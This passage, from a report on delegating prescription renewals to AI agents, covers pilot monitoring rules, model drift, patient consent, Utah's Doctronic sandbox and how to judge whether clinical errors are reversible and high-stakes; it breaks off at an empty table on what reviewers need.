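| The model, its instructions or its tools change | Returns the agent to shadow mode until it passes the tests again |
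| Total clinician time is no lower than the baseline after eight weeks of human-confirmed execution | Ends the pilot |

The practice should define a serious error in the same document. For metformin, such errors could include a prescription for the wrong patient, for a drug a clinician had stopped, or for a dose too high for the patient's kidneys.

A limit on common errors has to balance false alarms against slow detection. Suppose clinicians normally correct 2% of drafts, or about four in every 200, and the limit is nine corrections per block of 200. Even if the error rate stays the same, about one block in fifty will reach the limit by chance. At 84 drafts a day, that means roughly two false alarms a year. If the error rate doubles, the rule will detect it after about six working days on average. A limit of seven would detect the change sooner but raise false alarms far more often, and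 staff would soon start to ignore them.

Sampled review is too slow to be the only way to detect serious errors. If the practice eventually delegated every renewal and reviewed one in ten, the first serious error to appear in the sample would, on average, be the tenth to occur. Patients and pharmacists may report an error sooner.

There is little evidence on whether organisations follow rules like these. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI systems after launch, found many papers that recommend clear ownership and plans for retiring a system, but few that show how organisations monitor, change or retire one. Rehearsing a suspension once during shadow mode would at least show whether the owner knows how to turn the system off.

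### Model updates and drift

A clean record applies only to the version of the agent that produced it, so frequent updates can weaken the evidence for an agent even if they improve it. If the vendor replaces the model every month, the practice will see at most about 2,500 renewals from any one version. Even if it checked every one and found no serious errors, it could not show that the serious error rate was below about one in 840. With ten metformin renewals a day, that limit would be 1.4%.

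*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests reusing shadow-mode cases as a standard test set for later versions, since they resemble real work more closely than invented cases do. Gallifant and colleagues propose running the full labelled set whenever the vendor releases a new model. They would also send 5% of live cases to the new model so that staff can compare it with the old one, without using the new model's answers. They would accept the new version if its main scores stayed within three percentage points of the old ones and human reviewers flagged no more invented or unsafe content than before.

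A three-point drop in accuracy would be too large to allow for a renewal agent, because a fall from 99% to 96% would add three to four errors a day at this practice. The practice should require the new version to pass every planted case involving a serious error, and allow some variation only on minor faults, such as a clumsy message to the patient.

Performance can also change when the vendor has changed nothing, for example if a hospital redesigns its discharge letter and the list of stopped drugs moves to the second page. Gallifant and colleagues propose converting old labelled notes into new formats every three months and running the agent on them again. They would also track features such as the length and type of incoming notes, and raise an alert if any of these moved two standard deviations from normal for two weeks in a row. A small practice could check each week what share of requests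 the agent hands over and what share of letters it cannot read. A sudden fall in hand-overs deserves as much attention as a rise, because the agent may have stopped detecting problems.

### What to tell patients

In shadow mode, the agent does not change anyone's care, so a general notice is probably enough if privacy rules allow the vendor to process the records. NHS managers were able to approve the chest X-ray test as a service evaluation, partly because it left care unchanged. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* says that silent studies in American research usually qualify for a faster ethics review, but that the ethics board must still decide whether the software is a medical device. A practice that plans to publish its results should ask about ethics review before it starts.

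Patients have a stronger claim to be told about the agent once it sends prescriptions. *Informed consent and ethical considerations in AI for dentistry and medicine* (Allende, Ehsani and colleagues, 2026) describes informed consent as central to a patient's autonomy. Patients may reasonably assume that a doctor has looked at their prescription. The practice could explain the arrangement before the first delegated renewal and let anyone choose a clinician instead, without a longer wait. Each renewal could come with a short message: "An AI system renewed your metformin under rules set by our doctors. No doctor checked this prescription individually. Please call us if your dose has changed or you feel unwell." The message also gives the patient a chance to catch an error before taking the tablets.

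Asking for explicit consent respects patients more than letting them opt out, but it makes the results harder to interpret because the patients who agree may be younger, healthier and more comfortable with the patient portal. If most patients over 75 decline, the pilot will provide little evidence about them, and the practice should not extend the agent to them based on other patients' results. Legal requirements differ by location, so the lawyer who confirms that delegation is lawful should also review the consent wording.

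### Comparison and benefit

Some patients will have problems after a renewal no matter who handles it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a similar difficulty in studying an inhaled painkiller. The researchers planned to include 1,250 patients, enough to rule out liver problems in more than 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. But they expected about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a group of similar size who did not receive it.

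The practice could assign eligible requests at random, half to the agent and half to clinicians working as before. A reviewer who does not know whether the agent or a clinician handled each request would then check the results. This is fairer than comparing this spring with last spring, when the practice may have had different staff or fewer elderly patients. However, to detect a fall in serious errors from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability, the practice would need about 4,700 renewals in each group and 470 hours of checking. One practice can compare time and common mistakes, but it will need partners to compare serious harm. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that AI that helps choose heart drugs go through silent testing, a study with clinicians and then a randomised trial.

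Any measure of benefit has to account for the work the agent creates. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI for brain scans, recommends comparing clinicians with and without the software on review time, extra investigations and errors that matter to patients. For renewals, that work includes approving drafts, dealing with hand-overs, checking samples, testing updates and answering patients who don't understand the agent's messages.

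On the figures used earlier, human-confirmed execution cuts the clinicians' daily work on renewals from 360 minutes to 228. Delegating ten metformin renewals a day then saves ten minutes of approvals but adds six minutes of sampled review, so the net saving is four minutes a day, or about 17 hours a year. One round of tests takes 20 hours. If the practice delegated all 84 routine requests and sampled one in ten, it would save about 245 hours a year, but testing a new model every month without help would take 240 hours.

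The practice may therefore find that it gets most of the benefit without delegating anything. Delegation could still get patients their renewals faster. Someone who asks on a Friday evening could collect the tablets on Saturday instead of waiting for a clinician on Monday. The pilot should record how long patients wait and how many run out of their medicine, because shorter waits or fewer patients running out might justify delegation even if clinicians save almost no time.

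## Utah's trials of AI prescription renewal

The closest real equivalent to the hypothetical practice's pilot is in Utah. Since December 2025, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions through a chatbot made by Doctronic, a New York startup, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In July, human doctors were still reviewing every refill order, according to Perrone (2026) in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. Fortune (2026) described the launch as "no doctor required", but that was planned for a later phase.

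### What the state relaxed

In a regulatory sandbox, a government agrees not to enforce certain rules against a company while the company tests a product under supervision. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run one. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

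Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not penalise Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals. It also won't discipline a clinician who is named as the prescriber but had no contact with the patient. Doctronic doesn't have to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available, as telehealth providers normally must. Patients can still sue, privacy law still applies, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

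A state cannot waive federal law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

The agreement was for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as still running in November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

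### How a renewal runs

The agreement sets out these steps:

1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside verification company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the label and compares it with the dispensing history that pharmacies share. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the request to a physician licensed in Utah.
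3. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It also asks about any blood tests the drug calls for.
4. The software applies clinical guidelines. It hands over cases that fall outside them, contain conflicting information or suggest that the drug is causing harm. The patient can ask for a physician at any point.
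5. If the software approves the request, the pharmacy receives a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

If the software can't read the label or match the name at the second step, it gives the patient an email address for technical support instead of referring them to a doctor. This leaves patients who are about to run out of tablets without much help.

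Lindell's *Utah Launches AI-Powered Prescription Refills* reports that Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, which takes less than five minutes. The company says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The signed agreement doesn't require that price or any insurance, so both depend on the company.

### Which drugs are on the list

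The agreement lists 192 medicines, from melatonin and vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban. The software may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds in its May memo that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

That last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the drug list, which includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic points out that both need blood tests to be used safely. The list also includes metformin, although the office's own memo names it as a drug for which kidney results matter.

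Clinical experts had several riskier drugs removed before the launch. In May, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about others, the office proposed further restrictions:

| Medicines | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other heart rhythm drugs | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every refill, and send any "yes" to a physician; require current blood tests, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician review twice a year after that |
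| Prednisone and similar steroids | No autonomous renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

### When the agent may act alone

Physician review becomes lighter over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks each renewal after it is sent. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. In the terms used earlier, the first phase is human-confirmed execution and the other two are bounded delegated action.

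The signed agreement puts the first phase at 250 patients in total, but Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. If physicians found no serious error in 250 renewals of one drug class, the rule of three would put the upper bound on that class's error rate at about 1.2%. If the 250 were instead spread evenly over the list's nine classes, each would have about 28, and the bound would be roughly 10%. Blood thinners would probably have fewer than 28, because they make up only five of the 192 medicines.

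The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no passing threshold for any of these measures. State officials have said the system must show "consistent safety" before it moves on. That leaves them free to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results.

### Results so far

About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Among the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the software, Doctronic had rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

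Results for the first five months followed in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

The newest figures, which journalists obtained from the state, cover January to September. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. These figures don't necessarily contradict the earlier 72%, which may count only requests that reached a recommendation. Some requests may not have got that far because the patient failed the identity check or the drug isn't on the list.

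The company now reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state has begun its own check, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. They flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. How serious that is depends on how many renewals they reviewed, since 13 is about 2% of 600 but 6.5% of 200. The physicians may also have flagged renewals that did the patient no harm.

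### What agreement with physicians measures

Doctronic's 91% agreement rate means little without the share of all renewal requests that its physicians would have approved, because a high rate can come from easy cases. If physicians would approve 90% of all requests, a program that approved every request without reading it would agree with them 90% of the time.

If the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians rejected 9% of those recommendations, then physicians rejected a recommended renewal in about 6.5% of all cases, or one in 15. Physicians could stop those renewals in the first phase, but in the third phase most of them would go to the pharmacy.

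As in shadow mode, checking whether the software and the reviewer agree won't uncover anything both missed, such as a kidney test result that neither had access to. A reviewer who sees the software's recommendation first may also be inclined to accept it.

Agreement rates also do not measure what happens to patients. Under its agreement with Utah, Doctronic must report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", so a patient who goes to hospital after a bad renewal will appear in the figures only if the company finds out.

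Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. According to the company's proposal to the state, this widely repeated figure comes from 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, not prescription renewals. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of those visits.

### Objections and replies

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for years. They also objected to learning of the programme only after it went live.

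State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was checking every renewal, and they invited the board to examine the data as it came in. This is a good answer about the first phase, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, in which no physician makes a judgement before the prescription goes out.

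Other critics focus on information the software lacks. In JAMA Internal Medicine, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions noted that the public documents don't show that it has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as Nonalgorithmic reports. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) made a similar point about lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, noting that Doctronic's system can't measure a patient's blood pressure as a pharmacist can.

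The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to the patient's full record but decided against it. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and that Doctronic document the reason when they decline. A requirement would exclude many of the people the service could help most, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Missing medication also causes harm, including an estimated 125,000 American deaths a year, according to the memo. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone.

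The comparison with pharmacists is weaker than it looks because an emergency refill is a stopgap when a prescriber hasn't authorised more, while Doctronic's service can replace the visit at which someone would have checked the patient's kidneys. The office concedes much of this in the same memo, saying that past results matter most in chronic disease.

Liability is also unsettled. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. But the JAMA Internal Medicine critique, published at the end of August, still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told Stanford Law School that courts have not decided who is liable,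 mostly because no one has brought the question before them.

Outside security testers found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The state responded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. The hard stops are more reassuring, provided they work outside the language model, but they don't protect someone who gives false answers to get a drug on the list.

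Mello had also objected that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation and that patients who skip the visit lose a chance for preventive care, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The volunteer review partly meets the first objection, but the published results don't address the lost chance for preventive care.

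### Other pilots, and other states

Utah had used its sandbox for healthcare before. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance* describes agreements with ElizaChat for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and with Dentacor for help diagnosing dental conditions. In 2026 the state also let Legion Health renew prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines.

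Utah expanded its trials in October. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by two more companies, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. The new projects cover renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and will have outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026) reports that the acne pilot is the first in which a state has let an AI system issue initial prescriptions, though a doctor must review every case.

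Within a year, Utah's trials had moved from renewing prescriptions to starting new ones. Mello had warned of this kind of scope creep, although a doctor reviews every prescription in the acne pilot, which makes it less autonomous than the last phase of Doctronic's pilot.

Other states have been slower. Arizona, Delaware and Texas have active sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. By June Doctronic was in talks to enter Arizona and Wyoming, but in November it was still planning to expand beyond Utah.

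### Excluding by drug class

Utah's list shows why a regulator would want to base exclusions on the drug. Anyone can check whether flecainide is on the list, and the software can enforce the rule without assessing the patient. Clinicians can also correct the list one drug at a time, as they did before the launch and again in May.

The risk of renewing a prescription often depends more on the patient than on the drug. Metformin is safe for most people but dangerous for some whose kidneys are failing. Excluding it would deny quick renewals to thousands of patients to protect a few, while allowing it for everyone would put those few at risk. The office's proposals for blood thinners avoid that choice by adding conditions, such as a recent blood test, though the software would need access to the result to enforce them. A drug list would not help a patient who mentions chest pain while renewing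 a cholesterol tablet, because the danger has nothing to do with the tablet.

Utah's results don't apply to graver decisions. A renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, for 90 days at most, and a pharmacist sees it before the patient does. No agent in these pilots may decide whether to start chemotherapy or send someone with chest pain home. Even if all 600 or so completed renewals had been free of serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as one in 200, which would be far too high for decisions where an error can kill the patient the same day.

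## What makes a clinical decision irreversible and high-stakes

Utah sorted renewals by drug, but two errors with the same drug can end differently. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses to renew a patient's blood thinner. If the patient has three weeks of tablets left, staff can fix the mistake with a phone call. A patient who took the last tablet this morning could have a stroke before anyone calls. To tell such cases apart, a practice has to ask how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, whether staff can undo the action, and whether they can undo its effects.

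### Four separate properties

Severity is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision could be. Probability is how often a wrong decision of that kind leads to that outcome, which is different from how often the agent makes the mistake. For example, most patients who miss a week of a blood thinner come to no harm, but a few have a stroke.

Being able to undo an action is also different from being able to undo its effects. Staff can cancel a prescription in the software after the patient has swallowed a dose, but this doesn't remove the drug from the patient's body. Conversely, staff can't unsend a text that offers a patient the wrong appointment, but a second text usually fixes the problem.

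A decision is high-stakes if getting it wrong could cause death, lasting injury, or loss of liberty or of a chance of cure. Taken literally, that covers nearly everything a practice does, because even a misdirected appointment reminder could contribute to a death. The hypothetical practice therefore needs a cut-off. It might count an outcome only if at least one in 10,000 wrong decisions of that kind would lead to it. That number is invented, and another practice could reasonably choose a stricter one.

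The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which covers medical devices, separates some of these properties. It puts software that informs treatment decisions in the strictest class if those decisions may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health, and one class lower if they may cause a serious deterioration or lead to an operation. The rule doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. Read literally, it also ranks a slight but permanent hearing loss above a life-threatening infection that antibiotics can cure.

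Article 7 of the EU AI Act sets out the criteria the European Commission must consider before adding a use of AI to the law's high-risk list. The severity of harm and the ease of reversing it are separate criteria, but an outcome that harms health never counts as easily reversible. That rule may suit lawmakers deciding which products to regulate, but a clinic can't use it to choose between actions, because it classes both a two-day rash and a stroke as not easily reversible.

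### The correction window

An action is practically reversible if

time to notice + time to correct < correction window

The correction window closes when the harm becomes permanent. Time to notice ends when someone who can fix the error learns of it. Time to correct includes changing the record, reaching the patient and reversing the effect. If staff notice a wrong dose after two days and reach the patient a day later, and the drug takes two more days to clear, the error is corrected after five days. That is soon enough if the harm becomes permanent after ten days, but too late if it becomes permanent after three.

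Engineers use a similar measure, called process safety time, for factories and refineries. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event it would cause if the safety system did nothing. The system should respond quickly enough to prevent that event even in the worst conditions. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a definition in which the period ends a little earlier, when the corrective action must be complete.

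PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) splits the time between a fault and the accident it would cause into the time before the safety system triggers and the time the system then has to act. If a blocked valve would burst a vessel in ten minutes, and the pressure takes seven minutes to trigger a shutdown, the shutdown has three minutes to work. The first part corresponds to the time it takes to notice a clinical error, and the second to the time left to correct it.

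A practice should borrow the worst-case rule from factories, because an error that staff would normally find the next day may go unnoticed for four days if it happens on the Friday evening before a holiday weekend. The comparison has limits, since a pressure sensor measures continuously, while a practice may not hear from a patient for months. Engineers can also estimate when a vessel will burst, but the correction window differs between patients and nobody knows its exact length. The practice should plan for patients with short windows, because planning for the average would leave many of them unprotected.

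### A wrong statin dose

Suppose the agent renews a patient's simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, at 80 mg instead of 20 mg. *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* reports that the 80 mg dose is no longer approved. A nurse notices the error at a check six weeks later, and the patient returns to 20 mg the next day.

The main danger is myopathy, a form of muscle damage. *Independent risk factors for simvastatin-related myopathy* combined three trials and found 13 cases per 10,000 patients per year on 80 mg, compared with one on 20 mg. At that rate, six weeks on 80 mg would cause about 1.5 cases per 10,000 patients. The true figure could be nearer three, because myopathy was about twice as common in the first year as overall.

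Only 14 of the 171 cases in those trials involved severe muscle breakdown with organ damage. If the same share applies here, about one patient in 40,000 to 80,000 would develop it, well below the practice's cut-off. Most of the others would probably recover. *Effects of simvastatin 40 mg daily on muscle and liver adverse effects* reports that all seven patients who developed myopathy on simvastatin recovered from the myopathy after stopping the statin or a drug that interacted with it, though one patient's existing kidney failure got worse.

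The wrong dose is therefore practically reversible for nearly everyone if the nurse finds it at six weeks. If nobody noticed for a year, the risk of severe muscle breakdown would reach about one in 9,000, just over the cut-off. Slow detection can raise the stakes of an error as well as make it harder to correct.

### A stopped anticoagulant

Apixaban is a blood thinner that protects people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send clots to the brain. Suppose a hospital paused it for a patient's operation, and the agent misreads the hospital's letter as an instruction to stop it permanently. The agent closes the patient's renewal request on Monday, the day they take their last tablet. The drug's effect lasts at least 24 hours after the last dose, according to the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, but the patient soon loses most of the protection.

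A stroke can follow within days of stopping an anticoagulant. *Impact of Non-vitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulant Withdrawal on Stroke Outcomes* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2018) covers 719 patients at five Korean hospitals, 16 of whom had a stroke or a brief stroke-like attack after stopping apixaban or a similar drug. Half of these attacks came within seven days of stopping, and about a quarter within four. The attacks were also severe, with a median score of 16 on a standard stroke scale, compared with 5 for all 719 patients.

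A much larger study seems to contradict this, but both studies' medians partly reflect how they counted strokes. Mitchell, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and effectiveness of anticoagulation therapy in older people with atrial fibrillation*, followed 20,167 British patients aged 75 or over and found that strokes off treatment occurred a median of 182 days after treatment ended. They treated gaps of up to 60 days in the newer drugs as continuous treatment, so a stroke during a short gap counted as a stroke on the drug. Park and colleagues, by contrast, counted only patients who had stopped within the previous two months. We can't tell from either median what share of strokes occurs in the first week, but some clearly do, and the practice has to plan for them.

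The probability is easier to estimate. Mitchell and colleagues recorded 32.6 strokes per 1,000 patients per year off anticoagulants and 12.3 on them, or 1.7 extra strokes per 1,000 patients for each month off the drugs. Patients who stop may differ from those who continue, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses.

The FDA label gives a similar figure from the month after a large trial ended. Of the 6,791 patients coming off apixaban, 21 had a stroke or a clot elsewhere, compared with 5 of the 6,569 who had been taking warfarin, an older anticoagulant. That is 2.3 more events per 1,000 patients. Most of the apixaban patients were switching to warfarin or a similar drug, so this figure may understate the risk of stopping anticoagulants altogether. Together, the figures suggest that about one in 500 patients whose anticoagulant was wrongly stopped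 would have a stroke or other clot within a month because of the error.

If the practice reviews closed requests once a week, a clinician notices the mistake on day seven and the patient restarts the drug on day eight. By then, half the patients in the Korean series had had their attack. A next-day review could get the patient back on the drug by Tuesday evening, about when the protection starts to fade.

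| | Wrong statin dose | Stopped apixaban |
|---|---|---|
| Worst likely harm | Muscle breakdown with organ damage | Disabling or fatal stroke |
| Probability if the error happens | 1 in 40,000 to 80,000 over six weeks | About 1 in 500 over a month |
| Time to notice and correct | 43 days | 8 days with weekly review |
| Correction window | Months for most patients | Four days or less for some patients |
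| Practically reversible | Yes, for nearly everyone | Not with weekly review |

Even a short gap in anticoagulant treatment may be risky. *Evaluating the effect of inequalities in oral anti-coagulant prescribing on outcomes* found more clots among people who had stopped temporarily than among people who had never started. Some of those who stopped may have done so because they were already ill, which would raise their risk anyway.

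Stopping an anticoagulant can also be the right decision, because the stakes depend on the patient as well as the drug, as they do with metformin. *Oral anticoagulation discontinuation after atrial fibrillation ablation* pooled three randomised trials with 2,324 patients whose heartbeat had stayed regular for at least six months after a procedure to correct it. Over about two years, 0.69% of those who stopped anticoagulants had a stroke, compared with 0.86% of those who continued, and fewer of those who stopped had major bleeding.

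### Who approves the action

Safin and Balta (2026) write in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether an agent's action can be undone depends on what the software tool does and how hard the action is to roll back in practice, regardless of who authorised it. A clinician's approval therefore does not make an action reversible. They separate actions that are easy to undo, such as writing a draft or a pending entry, from those that are hard to undo, such as making a payment or a final submission.

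Who authorizes a clinical decision doesn't change how easily it can be reversed. A surgeon's signature doesn't make an operation easier to undo, and staff can cancel a metformin prescription just as easily whether an agent or a doctor wrote it. Requiring clinicians to approve every renewal may prevent some errors, but it doesn't change how long staff have to correct each one that remains.

Safin and Balta suggest "write staging" to make hard-to-reverse actions easier to undo. The agent writes to a draft layer, and nothing becomes final until a person or an automated process releases it. The hypothetical practice could hold each prescription until eight the next morning, so that anyone who spotted a mistake could discard it before it took effect. Staging doesn't help when the agent wrongly refuses a prescription, because the patient has no tablets whether the refusal is a draft or final. Holding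 a correct prescription also delays the tablets for a patient who is about to run out.

Whether an action can be reversed in practice depends on whether someone notices the error, as well as on how hard the action is to undo. A closed request can be reopened with one click, but only if someone knows it was closed by mistake. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public office uses an agent to forward documents by email. They class the emails as reversible, partly because the recipients can correct mistakes. Officials can do this if they know which documents belong to them, but a patient who receives wrong medical advice often can't tell that it is wrong.

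### What monitoring can change

Monitoring shortens the time it takes to notice an error, but not the time it takes to correct it, and it cannot reverse harm the patient has already suffered. If an ambulance needs 40 minutes to reach a patient who will suffer permanent harm in 30, noticing the error immediately would not prevent that harm.

Monitoring also has to check more than patients' symptoms. In the simvastatin trials, 131 of the patients with myopathy had attended a scheduled visit in the 28 days before diagnosis, where staff would have asked about muscle symptoms. Of these, 96 had reported no pain or weakness. Asking about symptoms would therefore miss many cases, whereas comparing each new dose with the last one a clinician signed would find the dosing error on the first day.

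The practice can sometimes lengthen the window instead. If patients ask for apixaban two weeks before they run out, the practice has two more weeks to find a wrongly closed request.

### Operations, life support and bad news

Once a surgeon has removed a healthy kidney, nobody can correct the mistake, so the check has to come before the first incision, while anyone in the room can still stop the operation. A mistaken decision to withdraw life support may also go unnoticed forever. If doctors withdraw a ventilator because a model predicts that the patient will die, the patient's death appears to confirm the prediction, even if it was wrong.

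A frightening test result sent by message is harder to classify. Suppose an agent tells a patient on Friday night that a scan shows a possible tumour, and a doctor explains on Monday that it is a harmless cyst. The action is irreversible because deleting the message cannot undo the patient's weekend of fear, but for most patients the harm is neither lasting nor severe. The stakes are higher for someone at risk of suicide, and the agent may not know about that risk.

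### Irreversible omissions

An irreversible omission is a failure to act whose harm becomes permanent before anyone notices and corrects it. It can be hard to recognise because the agent appears to have done nothing.

An agent's advice can cause irreversible harm even when a nurse can ring back to correct it. If an agent tells a patient with chest pain to wait until morning and the patient is having a heart attack, heart muscle can die within hours. A reviewer who reads the exchange at nine the next morning is prompt by the standards of a medical practice, but too late to prevent that damage. The patient could call an ambulance overnight, but the agent's advice makes that less likely.

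Failing to refer a possible cancer can usually be corrected for longer, perhaps weeks or months, but it can be just as irreversible because it also takes longer to notice. A wrong prescription appears in the log and a pharmacist may query it, whereas a missing referral leaves no log entry or tablets to alert anyone. The error may surface only when the patient returns with worse symptoms, and by then the cancer may no longer be curable. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI advice were also omissions.

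Each week, the practice could search for patients whose records mention a warning sign, such as unexplained bleeding, but contain no referral or test. Staff would then notice the omission within about a week, but the search would not help a patient whose remark the agent left out of the record.

### Copied entries and shared errors

If an agent deletes a genuine penicillin allergy from a patient's record and someone notices within the hour, restoring it takes a minute. A week later, the faulty allergy list may have gone out with a referral letter and reached a hospital and a pharmacy, and correcting the original doesn't correct the copies. The chance to reverse the error ends when someone relies on one of those copies to prescribe penicillin, and nobody can know when that will be.

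Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that an agent's risk depends partly on how far an action spreads before a person sees it. The article is an opinion piece without data, but spread matters when an incorrect entry is copied, because each copy adds to the time needed to correct it.

Actions that are easy to reverse one at a time can become irreversible in bulk. Suppose the agent misreads a rule and postpones a routine blood test by six months for 3,000 patients. If staff need five minutes to review and rebook each patient, the work will take 250 hours. At 20 hours a week, they will need more than 12 weeks, and some patients at the end of the queue may pass their correction window before staff reach them. The software could restore the original dates in a minute, but that wouldn't make up for tests patients had already missed.

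Small risks also add up across patients. If each postponed test has a one in 15,000 chance of causing lasting harm, a single postponement falls below the practice's cut-off. Across 3,000 patients, however, the chance that at least one suffers lasting harm is about 18%. The practice should therefore assess the largest batch of actions that one error could affect, which is roughly the number of actions per day multiplied by the number of days it takes to notice the error.

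### The grid

The grid sorts eleven possible errors in general practice by their stakes and by whether staff would usually correct them in time. The placements are judgements about what would happen if the decision were wrong.

| | Staff can usually correct it in time | Staff usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower stakes** | Offering a free appointment to the wrong patient<br>Booking a routine check for the wrong month<br>Renewing a statin at too high a dose, with a check at six weeks | Sending a frightening result that turns out to be harmless<br>Posting an appointment letter to an old address |
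| **High stakes** | Renewing metformin despite falling kidney function, with next-day review<br>Closing an apixaban request when the patient has two weeks of tablets left, with weekly review<br>Deleting a genuine allergy, with an alert to a clinician within the hour | Closing an apixaban request when the patient has run out, with weekly review<br>Telling a patient with a heart attack to wait until morning<br>Missing a possible cancer, with no search for missing referrals |

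A rule based only on high stakes would treat every error in the bottom row alike. It would keep an agent from doing most prescribing, including metformin renewals where a reviewer would find a mistake the next day. Patients would lose the faster renewals that are a main reason for using the agent.

A rule based only on irreversibility depends on how "irreversible" is defined. If it means that nobody can take the action back, the agent could not send any text messages. If it means that the software cannot undo the action, the agent could freely close apixaban requests, because staff can reopen them. Practical reversibility avoids both problems, but it still groups a letter sent to an old address with a missed heart attack, because it does not account for how severe the harm is.

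A practice has the most reason to consider keeping a decision with a clinician when it falls in the bottom right cell, and waiting for more information may also be most valuable there. Next-day review would move most of the closed apixaban requests to the left, and a weekly search would do the same for some of the missed cancers. The advice about chest pain would stay where it is, because a reviewer would have to read it within minutes, and a practice that can do that could have a nurse answer the patient instead.

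## Whether human review catches an agent's errors

A practice that leaves its riskiest decisions to a clinician relies on that clinician to notice the agent's errors. Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice give some reason to doubt this safeguard. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI and had about twelve minutes for each case still reasoned worse when the advice was wrong. The hypothetical practice planned to spend only one minute on each renewal.

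### What a reviewer needs

Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, point out that existing frameworks do not define how human oversight should scale with an agent's autonomy, or how much review is enough to be meaningful. They call for minimum conditions but do not spell them out for particular tasks. For approving a renewal, a clinician probably needs at least these five:

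| Condition | What it means for a renewal | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
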